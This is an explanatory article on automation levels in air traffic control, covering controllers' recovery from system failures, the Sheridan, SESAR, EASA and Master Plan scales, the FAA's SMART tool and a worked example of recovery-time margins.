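# Levels of automation in air traffic control and the loss of human ability to recover from AI failures

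## What air traffic controllers do and what recovering from a failure involves

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving, both in flight and on the ground at airports. People make most of the decisions today, with help from radar, radio and a lot of software. That is changing, and European planners want highly automated operation for some phases of flight by 2045. The safety case for such automation usually includes a person who watches the software and steps in when it fails. But the same automation could leave this person without the practice or time needed to recover from the failure.

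### The controller's job

A controller looks after one sector, a defined block of airspace. Sectors range from a few cubic miles near the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* In many centres two controllers share a sector. One talks to the pilots, while the other, the planner, agrees with controllers in neighbouring sectors how flights will cross the boundary.

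Controllers' first duty is separation, which means keeping aircraft at least a minimum distance apart. According to the magazine Flying, the radar minimum in the United States is 3 to 5 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and the exact figure depends on the facility and the quality of its radar data. A breach of the minimum is called a loss of separation. The aircraft may still be far from colliding, because the minimum includes a safety margin.

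Controllers keep aircraft apart by issuing clearances, which are permissions and instructions to pilots, such as to climb to a certain level or turn onto a certain heading. To choose the right clearance, a controller needs a mental picture of the whole sector, including where each aircraft will be some minutes from now. The US National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes controllers making a plan for the traffic, checking it against what they see and updating their "big picture" as they go. Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for this grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

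According to the same panel, controllers are good at drawing on long experience to solve problems they have never met before, but weak at detecting subtle and infrequent events. This is a problem if controllers become supervisors of automation, because failures in a reliable automated system are subtle and infrequent.

### The protections against collision

*The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a paper from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, describes three layers of protection against collisions between aircraft. The first is strategic conflict management, in which planners arrange traffic in advance, for example by limiting how many flights enter a sector. The second is separation provision, which is the controller's work. The last is collision avoidance, which is used when separation has already broken down.

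The short-term conflict alert is ground software that acts as a safeguard between the controller's own watchfulness and that last layer. It projects radar tracks a short way ahead and warns the controller if two aircraft are about to come closer than the minimum separation. The warning typically arrives 90 to 120 seconds before the closest point of approach, according to *Ground-based safety nets*, an article in a newsletter from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates air traffic management in Europe. The controller then has to assess the situation immediately and act. Designers also have to limit false alerts, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the body behind Europe's air traffic modernisation programme, so they cannot simply make the alert more sensitive.

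If that fails, the airborne collision avoidance system, which pilots mostly know as TCAS, takes over. It detects other aircraft directly and gives the crew spoken alerts without involving the ground. The first advisory, between 20 and 48 seconds before closest approach, alerts the crew to look out and get ready. The second, between 15 and 35 seconds before, instructs them to climb or descend. Both ranges come from the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022), hosted by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate by data link so that the manoeuvres are complementary. They aim for a gap of 300 to 700 feet, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary. This is enough to avoid a collision but well below the 1,000 feet a controller would want.

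EUROCONTROL's *Safety Nets* (2017) says that alerts of this kind can cut risk by up to a factor of ten if the operators set them up and use them properly. But if separation provision became a hundred times less dependable, a tenfold reduction would still leave the risk ten times higher than under the old separation with no alerts. Under ICAO's concept, separation must reach its required level of safety without counting collision avoidance. ICAO also requires collision avoidance, the last layer, to work without the components that separation depends on.

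The ground alert is not independent in this way, because it uses the same surveillance data as the controller's screen. *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004) describes a centre where every controller's picture froze when the computer that merges data from several radars failed. Controllers could get a picture back by switching to a single radar, but the conflict alert stayed off until the merged picture returned, so they lost it when they needed it most. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup.

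The alerts also don't always arrive in order. EUROCONTROL warns that the ground and airborne systems may go off at about the same time after a sudden manoeuvre. Even when an alert works, someone still has to act on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Scientific American reported that controllers in the tower had seen warnings for at least 20 seconds before the collision and had tried to notify both aircraft.

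### Three ways for automation to fail

Shorrock and Straeter reviewed the research on recovery for EUROCONTROL and drew on interviews with thirty staff in three European centres, including controllers, supervisors and engineers. The study is old and relies on what people remembered or expected, and controllers using the equipment of the time made nearly all the decisions themselves. It is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong during a recovery, though it can't reliably tell us how often these problems occur.

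They sort technical failures into seven types. For the person at the screen, a coarser division into three matters more.

In the simplest kind of failure, a function stops working. For example, the radar picture freezes and a yellow cross appears over it, or a printer stops producing the paper strips that controllers use to track each flight. This is disruptive, but everyone can tell that something has broken.

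Sometimes the function keeps running and gives a wrong output that the controller notices. Faulty graphics cards at one centre garbled the text on the displays. Controllers at two centres had seen "ghost tracks", where one aircraft appears twice. They could usually tell which track was real, though with some doubt.

The third kind is a wrong output that the controller does not notice. Each aircraft transmits a code, and a computer on the ground matches the code to a callsign, which appears beside the aircraft's dot on the controller's screen. If the matching goes wrong, two aircraft can appear under each other's callsigns while everything on the screen still looks normal. The controller may find out only after telling one aircraft to descend and seeing the other descend instead.

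Shorrock and Straeter expected wrong data to become more common relative to outright loss, because hardware was becoming more dependable and centres were duplicating it, while software was spreading. Software goes wrong because of mistakes in its design rather than wear, so a second copy contains the same mistakes. They based this forecast on general trends, without failure counts, but the logic holds up well. They also cite a review of US incident reports by Mosier and colleagues (1994), which found that in most cases the automation was doing exactly what its designers intended, so a supervisor waiting for something to break would have missed the problem.

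### Recovery, step by step

SKYbrary's *Recovery from Failure* (2024) defines recovery as continuing an operation to a safe conclusion even though a critical part has failed. For a controller, this means noticing that automation has failed, working out what is wrong and bringing the traffic back to safety. Shorrock and Straeter divide the process into detection, diagnosis, correction and a period of monitoring afterwards. Correction can usefully be split into choosing a response and carrying it out, because different things go wrong in each. In practice the order varies, and people under time pressure often act first and diagnose later.

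**Detecting the failure.** A yellow cross is hard to miss. A dead radio is easier to miss, because controllers often get no indication until they speak and nobody answers. Late data is even harder to notice, because when a flight strip has not arrived, controllers see the same thing as if the flight did not exist. The engineers who monitor the equipment instead get too many warnings, most of which need no action because the system corrects itself. One centre discovered that a flood of error messages could clog a local network and disable forty adjacent workstations. The engineers would have received a single warning among all the others. The centre has since dealt with that hazard.

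To diagnose a failure, the controller needs to know which information is still trustworthy, while the engineer needs to know what broke. If callsigns have been swapped, the controller has to work out which two aircraft are involved, perhaps by asking a pilot to "squawk ident", which makes that aircraft stand out on the radar display. People go wrong by settling on an early explanation and interpreting all later evidence to fit it. They can also mistake a fault in the display for a fault in the aircraft, or the reverse. Controllers and engineers use different terms for the same problem, so a controller's report may lead an engineer to look for the wrong fault at first.

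**Choosing a response.** All the centres had procedures for aircraft emergencies, but only two had procedures for failures of the control system itself. One of these issued "fallback briefs", short guides for each role and each foreseen fault, and staff had used some of them successfully. At the other centres controllers would have to improvise, and even where procedures existed, some controllers did not know them well. Training also had gaps. At one centre, newer controllers learned that a total loss of radar was impossible, so nobody trained them for it. Controllers at a second centre thought it unlikely but possible. At a third, it had happened frequently until a new system arrived about two years earlier.

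When a system fails, the controller tries to reach a steady state, in which the situation has stopped getting worse and the flights already in the sector can continue safely. The strongest measure is to stop new traffic. When flight data processing failed at one centre, flow managers cut the permitted rate of entry to zero and supervisors recalled all staff to the control room. If the data had not come back within six minutes, the centre declared manual operations, and controllers wrote flight strips by hand and arranged handovers by voice.

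All this needs people and working backups, and the interviews revealed gaps in both. One centre had just enough staff to fill its positions on a normal day. Another lost sixty communication lines for six to eight hours, fortunately while traffic was light. Its controllers then found that they did not have the airports' telephone numbers, which were stored only as quick-dial buttons on the disabled telephones.

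**Restoring normal service.** Going back to automation is itself hazardous. Staff have to update the computer on everything that happened while it was down, while still controlling traffic by hand. A centre may have to cut traffic a second time to make room for this, and may have to wait until late at night to restore full service. Even a very brief fault can cause a long delay. At the Seattle centre in January 1999, a routine test interrupted the power for less than a second. Controllers restored limited service within a few minutes, using an emergency radio and paper strips, but the radar displays took between 45 and 75 minutes to come back. After a repair, staff have to keep monitoring the system in case the fault is only hidden.

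This work led to the Recovery from Automation Failure Tool (RAFT), a structured exercise for a group of people who know a planned system. They take one possible disturbance at a time and trace it from its cause through its effects on traffic to the likely recovery, asking at each stage what would help or hinder the people involved. Shorrock and Straeter proposed it as a way to predict problems before a system enters service, and recommended further work to test it.

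### Why an aircraft cannot simply stop

Many machines have a safe state, in which they can stay without danger. A train that loses its signalling can stop on the track and wait, but an airliner has to keep moving to stay up, and it uses fuel the whole time. The closest it can come to stopping is to fly a holding pattern. When the main and backup power both failed at Sydney's control centre during the evening peak in July 2000, the fallback was for pilots to talk to one another and fly holding patterns laid down in advance. The power was off for about two minutes, and the computers needed another ten to restart. Aircraft can wait out an outage of that length in a holding pattern, but they still have to land afterwards.

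For this reason the control system has to degrade gracefully, which means losing some functions while keeping the essential ones. *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, Edwards and Lee's interview study with twelve retired US controllers, calls this a necessity in a field where no physical barriers protect aircraft in flight. The National Research Council noted that the main method in practice is to have fewer aircraft in the air. This works, but not immediately, because closing a sector to new arrivals does not remove the flights already inside it. A controller with twenty flights in the sector still has to handle them during the first few minutes, when the available information is worst.

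ICAO points out that losing a component can also increase the distance that the rules require between aircraft, because the remaining equipment is less precise. Aircraft that were properly spaced a moment earlier are then too close together, even though none of them has done anything wrong. Until someone moves them farther apart, only collision avoidance makes up for the missing distance.

Controllers have so far recovered from system failures rather well. Those whom Shorrock and Straeter interviewed said that no loss of separation had resulted from one. Frank Brenner, in a foreword to EUROCONTROL's magazine HindSight, called the human being "the most effective form of safety net we know". But the controllers who recovered were largely separating the traffic themselves when the equipment failed, so they already had a mental picture of it and were in practice. Shorrock and Straeter saw a problem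 with expecting the same under more automation. If designers automate a task because people do it badly, it makes little sense to rely on people to do it well when the automation fails. A supervisor might need longer to recover than the traffic allows, and would then not be an effective safeguard. It is unclear how much work automation can take over before that happens.

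## How levels of automation are defined, and who each level expects to handle a failure

A level of automation is a step on a scale that describes how much of a task a machine does and how much people do. Aviation has several of these scales, and the same number can mean different things on different scales. Level 4 on one scale is a computer that suggests a course of action, while on another it is a computer that runs a stretch of airspace without telling anyone what it is doing. Most of the scales describe only automation that is working, so readers usually have to work out who is supposed to act when it fails by asking who at that level still has the information and authority to do so.

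### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Signals travel slowly and poorly through water, so an operator on a ship cannot steer every movement of a vehicle on the seabed and has to leave some decisions to its computer. The scale grades how many. Sheridan restated it in 2000 with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, and most people now use that version:

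1. The person makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer cuts the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.
7. The computer acts and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts and reports only if the person asks.
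9. The computer acts and reports only if its own program judges that the person should know.
10. The computer decides and does everything and takes no account of the person.

The difference between Levels 5 and 6 matters a lot for recovery when a controller has stopped paying attention. Level 5 requires the controller's approval, so the lapse blocks a bad instruction by accident, while at Level 6 the same lapse lets it through. But Level 5 also delays good instructions until the controller approves them, and two aircraft may be converging in the meantime.

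From Level 7 upwards, the person can only respond to what the computer has already done, and the levels differ in what the person finds out. A weakness of Level 9 is that the computer won't report an error it can't detect.

### Four functions instead of one task

The ten levels mostly cover choosing and acting. They barely cover how information reaches the screen, even though the worst failure in the previous section, the swapped callsigns, happened at that stage.

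*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, divides the work into four functions and allows each its own level of automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later built its own scale on this model, and summarizes the four functions roughly as follows. Information acquisition is sensing and recording data. Information analysis is working out what the data imply, such as where an aircraft will be in five minutes. Decision-making is choosing among the alternatives, and action implementation is carrying out the choice.

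The two collision alerts from the previous section show why the division is useful. The short-term conflict alert acquires and analyses data, then leaves the decision to the controller. TCAS also makes the decision, and the crew normally only has to fly the manoeuvre. If the conflict alert fails to sound, the controller has lost a warning but can still see the traffic and choose a response. A crew given a wrong instruction by TCAS would have a few seconds to reject it and little independent information to judge it by.

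For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues also recommended that designers could heavily automate the acquisition and analysis of information, provided that the system proved reliable. For high-risk decisions, however, the computer should do no more than suggest a preferred option, which is Level 4 of the ten. Part of their reasoning was that people who stop making decisions lose awareness and skill, and are then badly placed to step in when the automation fails. European planners now aim well past that limit. They expect to develop automation until it handles situations at least as well as a system that includes a human. That would remove one reason for the limit, but there would still be concern about whether people could step in when the automation failed.

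### The SESAR matrix and the scale of 2020

Researchers in SESAR, the European modernisation programme, turned the four functions into a grid, which Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg presented in 2012 as the Level of Automation Taxonomy. Each function has its own column of steps: A0 to A5 for acquisition, B0 to B5 for analysis, C0 to C6 for decisions and D0 to D8 for actions. A designer rates a tool in every column, so the tool gets a profile of four ratings instead of a single number.

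In the decision column, people decide alone at C0 and with a simple aid, such as a paper strip, at C1. At C2 the computer proposes options, and the controller can think of others. At C3 the controller can only pick from the computer's options or ask for new ones, which is a problem if all of them rest on the same bad data. From C4 the computer decides. It informs the controller at C4, only on request at C5, and never at C6.

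The action column is more useful for questions about recovery because its upper levels grade how far a person can still watch the machine and stop it. At D5, the computer starts and carries out a sequence of actions by itself, and the controller can follow the whole sequence, change it or interrupt it. At D6, the controller can interrupt the sequence but not change it. At D7, the controller sees only part of the sequence and has few chances to stop it, and at D8 the controller can neither watch nor intervene. EASA points to the underlying distinction between automation that supports a person's action and automation that acts on its own, which appears in a version from the research project HARVIS (2019).

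SESAR used a much simpler scale for its public targets. The 2020 edition of the European ATM Master Plan, the continent's planning document for air traffic management, had a single scale from 0 to 5. At Level 0, automation helped people acquire and analyse information. Level 1 added support for decisions, and Level 2 added support for carrying them out, though a person always started the action. At Level 3, conditional automation, the machine could start some actions itself, and at Level 4, high automation, it could start most of them. Level 5 was full automation, in which the machine performed every task in all conditions, with no human operator.

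This scale measured automation largely by whether the machine did some, most or all tasks. If a machine starts "most" actions, the controller starts the few that remain, but a planner can't tell whether the controller is also expected to take over the machine's actions if it fails. Only Level 5 made this clear, because it left no one to take over.

### The 2025 Master Plan

The SESAR Joint Undertaking (SESAR JU) launched a new edition of its *European ATM Master Plan* in February 2025. The plan's automation scale now runs from 0 to 4. Level 5 has been dropped from the definitions and does not appear in the roadmap chart. The scale also assigns a human role to each level from 1 upwards and rates how much authority the person keeps, so it is much clearer than its predecessor about who is in charge.

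At Level 0, low automation, a computer gathers, exchanges and analyses information, while the controller makes all the decisions and implements them. If something fails, the controller is short of information but already handling the traffic, as were the controllers Shorrock and Straeter interviewed.

At Level 1, decision support, the controller becomes an "enhanced decision-maker". The computer shows several options or a "solution space", the full range of actions that would work, such as all the headings that would keep an aircraft clear of the others. The controller chooses an action and gives the instruction. A bad option does no harm until a controller picks it, and that controller can then watch the aircraft respond.

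At Level 2, resolution support, the controller is a "director". The computer now works out the best solution, and the controller accepts it or comes up with a different one. The computer then carries out the action "when due and if safe", so it can hold back an action that has become dangerous since the controller approved it. The controller therefore also has to monitor whether the aircraft has received the approved instruction.

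Level 3 is conditional automation, with the controller as "supervisor". The computer selects the solution and implements it without waiting for approval. The supervisor decides which aircraft the automation should guide and can override it, typically because they have information that the computer lacks. The supervisor is also expected to find failures, although no approval step makes them look at each decision before it takes effect.

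At Level 4, confined automation, the computer makes all decisions and carries out all actions "silently" within a scope its designers set in advance, with a person as "safeguarder". Outside that scope, the automation prompts the safeguarder to supervise it, and any intervention by the safeguarder returns the operation to Level 3.

SESAR JU rates the person's authority as full at Levels 0 to 2, partial at Level 3 and limited at Level 4. Responsibility for recovery does not fall as quickly. At Level 4 the person has the least authority and the least to do of these levels, but is still responsible for stepping in when the automation alerts them.

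The targets are ambitious:

- By 2030, European air traffic management should operate at Level 0, with machine learning entering some supporting tasks. Developers should by then have made significant progress on new platforms for Level 2 and above.
- By 2035, it should operate at Level 2, with the help of speech recognition, better prediction of flight paths, tools that direct the controller's attention and earlier detection of conflicts.
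- By 2045, it should operate at Level 4 for certain phases of flight, and at lower levels whenever a situation falls outside the scope.

In 2025, European controllers had limited support from tools that detect and resolve conflicts, and they gave most clearances by voice. They could send simple clearances by data link to aircraft in cruise, but pilots could not load these directly into the aircraft's systems.

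The roadmap's chart has a row for Level 3, but the roadmap sets no milestone year for it, even though Level 4 hands back to that level. Controllers would go from approving each solution in 2035 to guarding a silent system ten years later, and it is unclear how much routine supervising they would do in between. They could do some in phases of flight that stay at lower levels, but the roadmap's milestones do not name the phases that will reach Level 4.

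Removing Level 5 is a smaller step back from full automation than it may appear. The plan still describes certain phases of flight as fully automated by 2045, with the system able to handle "both nominal and non-nominal situations", meaning normal and abnormal ones. The person's remaining tasks are those too complex for the automation. The old Level 5 was easier to reason about in one respect, because with no operator to call on, its designers would have had to provide a technical fallback. Level 4 keeps an operator, so a safety case can rely on that person without anyone having shown that they can do the job.

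### What Level 4 asks of the machine and the person

Level 4 works only if the automation can detect that it is close to its limits. An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is built to work in, which may include geography, weather and anything else that affects whether it performs as intended. EASA uses this term only for the narrower conditions of the machine-learning part and uses "operational domain" for the system as a whole.

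Checking against such limits is hard because, as EASA notes, the permitted range of one condition can depend on the value of another. Forty aircraft might be within the limits in clear weather but outside them when thunderstorms close half the sector. The automation therefore has to monitor combinations of conditions, and its designers have to anticipate which combinations matter.

The automation also has to alert the person early enough, and SESAR JU's descriptions differ slightly on when it does so. In the definition of Level 4, the automation requests supervision if it is *outside* its scope. In the description of the safeguarder's role, which also appears in the online version, *Automation roadmap*, it suggests moving to Level 3 or lower when it is *at risk* of leaving that scope. The difference could decide whether a recovery succeeds, because an early warning gives the person some time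 while the automation is still dependable, whereas a late request comes when the automation is already working in conditions it wasn't designed for.

Somebody then has to take the traffic. The roadmap uses the word "suggests", which means someone has to accept the suggestion. It doesn't specify what happens if the safeguarder is busy with another request, doesn't understand the suggestion, or judges that they can't take the traffic.

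Returning to Level 3 also demands a lot of the safeguarder. After not making the decisions, they become a supervisor who must decide which aircraft to leave to the automation and which to guide personally, and this requires a picture of the whole sector. If the automation is at fault, Level 3 may not help, because it relies on the same software to choose and carry out solutions. The person would then need Level 2, 1 or 0, and would have more of the work to do at each lower level.

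Other parts of the plan could make this harder. SESAR JU expects controllers to serve wider areas than before, with their competence tied to operating the system instead of to particular sectors. This would make staffing more flexible, but the person who receives a call for help might know the software better than the local traffic. SESAR JU also wants the system to handle far more traffic than it does now, with about 16 million flights a year forecast for 2050, compared with a peak of nearly 11 million in 2019. The safeguarder may therefore have to accept traffic that no controller could have built up manually.

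The hand-back in Level 4 deals with situations that are too hard for automation that is working properly. It offers much less protection against the three kinds of automation failure described in the previous section. If the function stops altogether, it can't send a request for help, so a separate monitor has to raise the alarm. If its output is visibly wrong, the safeguarder may notice, but only if they are looking at a system that normally works silently. If the output is wrong but looks normal, as when two aircraft carry each other's callsigns, every condition may be within its limits, and the automation will not send a request.

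SESAR JU plans to track how well the system performs over time and to look for "leading indicators", early signs that it is degrading. It also wants each person's responsibilities to match human capabilities and limitations, and training schemes that let controllers keep the skills they need. These aims fit the problem well, but they don't yet include limits on how much traffic a safeguarder can accept, or how quickly.

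### EASA's AI levels

EASA has to decide what evidence a developer must produce before a system planned by SESAR JU can enter service. The agency groups applications into three levels: assistance to humans (Level 1), teaming between humans and AI (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3). It introduced these levels in its AI roadmap, and the Master Plan aligns its automation strategy with the current version, *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). The second issue of an EASA concept paper on machine learning gives the exact definitions and splits each level in two.

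On EASA's scale, Level 1A systems help the user acquire or analyse information, and Level 1B systems help the user make decisions. At both levels, the user makes every decision and carries out every action. The remaining levels depend on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval.

At Level 2A, the system acts automatically under the user's direction. The user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action, so they keep full authority. At Level 2B, the system makes some decisions relatively independently. The user can still intervene in every action but has only partial authority, because the definition no longer includes cross-checking every decision.

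At Level 3A, the system has full authority to make and implement decisions, with a person as a safeguard who can override selected decisions "upon alerting" when safety requires it. At Level 3B, no user is involved and no one can override the system.

EASA calls Level 2A cooperation, in which the designers fix the division of tasks in advance, and Level 2B collaboration, in which the division can change from moment to moment. EASA gives an example of collaboration from the cockpit, where the AI system manages the speed during a descent while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim. A changing division can suit the situation better, but it adds a step to any recovery, because the person has to know which tasks the machine had at that moment before taking them over. EASA therefore expects the two sides in a collaboration to share situation awareness, although it concedes that a machine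 has only a "situation representation".

SESAR JU matches each of its levels to an EASA level: Level 0 to 1A, Level 1 to 1B, Level 2 to 2A, Level 3 to 2B and Level 4 to 3A. Under both scales, the human has full authority at SESAR Levels 0 to 2 and their EASA equivalents, partial authority at Level 3/2B and limited authority at Level 4/3A. EASA's Level 3B has no SESAR equivalent because it describes the kind of operation that the Master Plan's old Level 5 covered.

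The pairing applies only when the automation uses AI. SESAR JU notes that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI, and EASA classifies only systems that contain a machine-learning model. A Level 4 tool built with conventional software would therefore have no EASA level, though the person safeguarding it would face the same difficulties.

The two scales also differ in whether a level can change over time. In the Master Plan, the level describes the current state of the operation and can drop from 4 to 3 during the day. EASA assigns a fixed level to the product, based on the highest level that any of its functions reaches, and a developer in doubt has to assume the higher one. A Level 3A system therefore stays at that level even after it hands its traffic back to a controller. This is sensible for a regulator, because the hardest thing a system does should determine how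 strictly it is examined.

EASA also expects developers to describe from the start how people will use the system when it is not performing as expected. But the concept paper's guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. It leaves Level 3 to later work, partly because giving a machine full authority raises the question of who is accountable for the result. EASA considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2.

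### The scales side by side

The table compares the scales, with the functions defined by Parasuraman and colleagues in the first column. The scales divide the levels at different points, so the matches are approximate, except between the 2025 plan and EASA's levels. The older scales do not assign responsibility for failures, so their entries in the last column are inferred from who still makes the decisions.

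| Functions the machine performs | Ten levels | SESAR matrix (decision, action) | 2020 Master Plan | 2025 Master Plan | EASA AI level | Who handles a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires and analyses information | 1 | C0–C1, D0–D1 | 0 | 0 | 1A | The controller, who is already doing the work |
| Also offers options or a suggestion | 2–4 | C2–C3, D0–D2 | 1 | 1 | 1B | The controller, who has to reject a bad suggestion |
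| Also acts, once a person approves | 5 | C2–C3, D3–D4 | 2 | 2 | 2A | The controller, by refusing approval or stopping the action |
| Decides and acts while a person watches | 6–7 | C4, D5–D6 | 3 | 3 | 2B | The supervising controller, who has to notice and override |
| Decides and acts alone within set limits | 8–9 | C5, D7 | 4 | 4 | 3A | The automation itself, then a controller whom it alerts |
| Decides and acts with no person involved | 10 | C6, D8 | 5 | None | 3B | No person, so a technical backup has to |

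The 2025 plan's Level 4 is closest to Level 9 of the original ten. The automation notifies the person only when its program determines that the person needs to know.

The last column also shows that what the person has to do first changes. In the upper rows, the controller comes across the failure while handling traffic. In the fourth row, the controller has to look for it, and in the fifth, the controller has to wait for a call and be ready to respond.

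### An example: the FAA's SMART tool

An example of how the scales work in practice is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), an AI tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now uses to help prevent congestion. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), SMART continuously analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions to predict where flights will get in each other's way, and it coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart. It therefore belongs to strategic conflict management, the first of ICAO's three layers of protection, not to the controller's work of separating aircraft.

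SMART began operating on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main airports around Washington. On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending the tool to all 22 of the country's en route centres, which control traffic between airports. Citing FAA figures, Pope (2026) reported in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* that 180 flights had by then taken new routes with SMART's help. On average, each flight was about 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel.

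FAA specialists in Washington review SMART's output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities that control the airspace. Local managers then decide whether to act on them, although local controllers make this decision according to an Ars Technica report reproduced in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion Across Entire US* (2026). Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that controllers remain responsible for separation throughout.

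On this description, SMART is at about Level 4 of the ten levels, because it suggests a course of action but cannot carry it out. Of the four functions, it does a great deal of acquisition and analysis, using about 200 data streams. It does a moderate amount of decision-making and takes no action. In the SESAR matrix, it would be high in columns A and B and at or near D0 for action. It would be at C2 for decisions, because people can still think of other solutions.

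SMART would have been at Level 1 on the 2020 Master Plan's scale. It also fits Level 1 of the 2025 plan, though less clearly, because it proposes one best route, which is a feature of the new Level 2. But Level 2 automation also implements the route after a person approves it, whereas people implement the routes SMART proposes. On EASA's scale, SMART would be at Level 1B if its models use machine learning, though EASA has no authority over American systems.

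If SMART went down, managers would have to plan the traffic without it, probably with more delays. A poor recommendation would affect a flight only if both the specialists and the local managers let it through. If that sent too many aircraft toward a sector with bad weather, the controllers there would have more traffic than they should. They could still refuse new flights, and they would still be separating aircraft themselves with their usual tools. Recovering from this would be much easier than recovering from a failure of automated separation.

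On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before going nationwide. Ryan and Pope both noted that the announcement of the expansion did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The announcement came 50 days after the launch, so if the evaluation began at launch, it still had 40 days to run. A week before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI (Ryan 2026, *Duffy*). The human checks are only as good as the reviewers' ability to recognise a bad recommendation, which depends on the training the lawmakers asked about.

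### What a single number leaves out

Critics of single-number scales object that they hide which function a machine has taken over. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop defining levels of autonomy because they had not helped designers much. A single number would not distinguish SMART, which suggests departure times, from a tool that suggested headings to a controller with two aircraft converging, because both would be at Level 1. The controller might have a minute or two to spot a bad suggestion, while the managers using SMART may have hours.

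A single number also may not show how much a person depends on the machine's information. Two Level 1 tools could offer the same options, but one might display the full radar picture while the other displays only the flights its software selects as relevant. If the software misses an aircraft, only the user of the first tool can see the omission. The SESAR matrix would separate these tools in its first columns, while the Master Plan's scale would put both at Level 1.

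Defenders of simple scales reply that planning needs them. The steps in the SESAR matrix's four columns can be combined into 2,268 different profiles, most of which nobody would build. That is too many for a plan that has to coordinate investments by dozens of organisations over twenty years. A target such as "Level 2 by 2035" is one that every organisation can understand and budget for. EASA, as a regulator, has a similar need because it uses its AI level to help determine how many requirements a developer must meet. The 2025 plan also keeps the detail, since its chart of levels still has separate columns for perception, analysis, decision and execution.

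Both sides have a point, but they mostly have different uses in mind. A single number is good enough for a timetable but a poor basis for claiming that a person can rescue the system. That depends on which functions the machine performs, what the person can still see and how long they have to respond in the traffic at the time. The matrix covers the machine's functions and some of what the person can see, but none of the scales includes time.

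## Why higher automation can leave people too little time to recover

*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a National Research Council report requested by the FAA, considers the time that these scales leave out. It concluded that automation could both shorten the time controllers have to deal with a failure and lengthen the time they need.

### The panel's argument

One of the main reasons to automate is to fit more aircraft into the same airspace, so the panel expected almost any new tool to raise capacity. If airlines use that capacity, aircraft fly closer together. Traffic probably also becomes more complex, because software can give each flight its own route instead of a standard airway that looks much the same every day. If something then fails, controllers have less time before two aircraft come too close and fewer safe ways to move them apart. The panel noted that in the extreme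 case, aircraft are so tightly packed that there is no safe way to separate them.

The same changes make controllers slower to respond correctly. Their situation awareness falls because complex traffic is harder to picture and dense traffic takes more work to monitor. They also lose skill at the tasks the automation has taken over because they no longer practice them.

The panel drew this as a graph with two lines. As the level of automation rises, recovery time rises and available time falls. The panel called the rise in recovery time "plausible, but hypothetical". It had little doubt that unused skills decay, but nobody knew by how much in air traffic control. It also thought that some automation could improve awareness by presenting information more clearly or cutting the workload to a manageable level. For example, controllers using a tool that predicts conflicts might lose some ability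 to project flight paths in their heads but still become better at solving the conflicts. The panel therefore predicted the direction of each effect and left the sizes to be measured in later experiments on awareness and skill.

### The margin

According to the National Research Council, the safety consequences of a failure depend on how far the available time exceeds the recovery time:

**margin = available time − recovery time**

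Available time runs from the failure until harm can no longer be avoided. Recovery time also starts at the failure, even if nobody notices it until later, and ends with effective action. For a controller, recovery time includes the seconds in which the crew hears the instruction, reads it back and starts to turn. If recovery time exceeds available time, the recovery comes too late.

Suppose two airliners are flying straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 480 knots. They close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. If the automation fails when they are 40 miles apart, they will breach the 5-mile minimum in about 131 seconds and meet 19 seconds later. The 5-mile minimum is a cautious deadline, but controllers have to work to it.

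A controller who recovers in 60 seconds has a margin of 71 seconds. If recovery takes 150 seconds, the controller is 19 seconds too late, and only TCAS could have kept the aircraft apart. The short-term conflict alert would sound 30 to 60 seconds after the failure, if it was still working. A controller who noticed nothing before the alert would have 71 to 101 seconds for the rest of the recovery.

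Recovery times vary a lot between people and between failures, and the slow recoveries cause losses of separation. Suppose that controllers have 131 seconds to recover from this failure, and that their recovery times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow cases. If half of them would recover within 60 seconds and 99 in 100 within 131 seconds, the median margin is 71 seconds and one failure in a hundred ends in a loss of separation. If years of supervising automation made every recovery take a third longer, the median margin would fall only to 51 seconds, but about seven failures in a hundred would end in a loss of separation. Someone who tracked only the median would miss this sevenfold rise.

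The panel warned policy makers about this choice between median and worst-case times. Slow responses are the hardest to measure. They are rare, so a study needs many trials to catch them, and people in a simulator usually know something may go wrong. The National Research Council therefore recommended research on how to extrapolate response times from simulators to real operations.

### When one controller can no longer keep up

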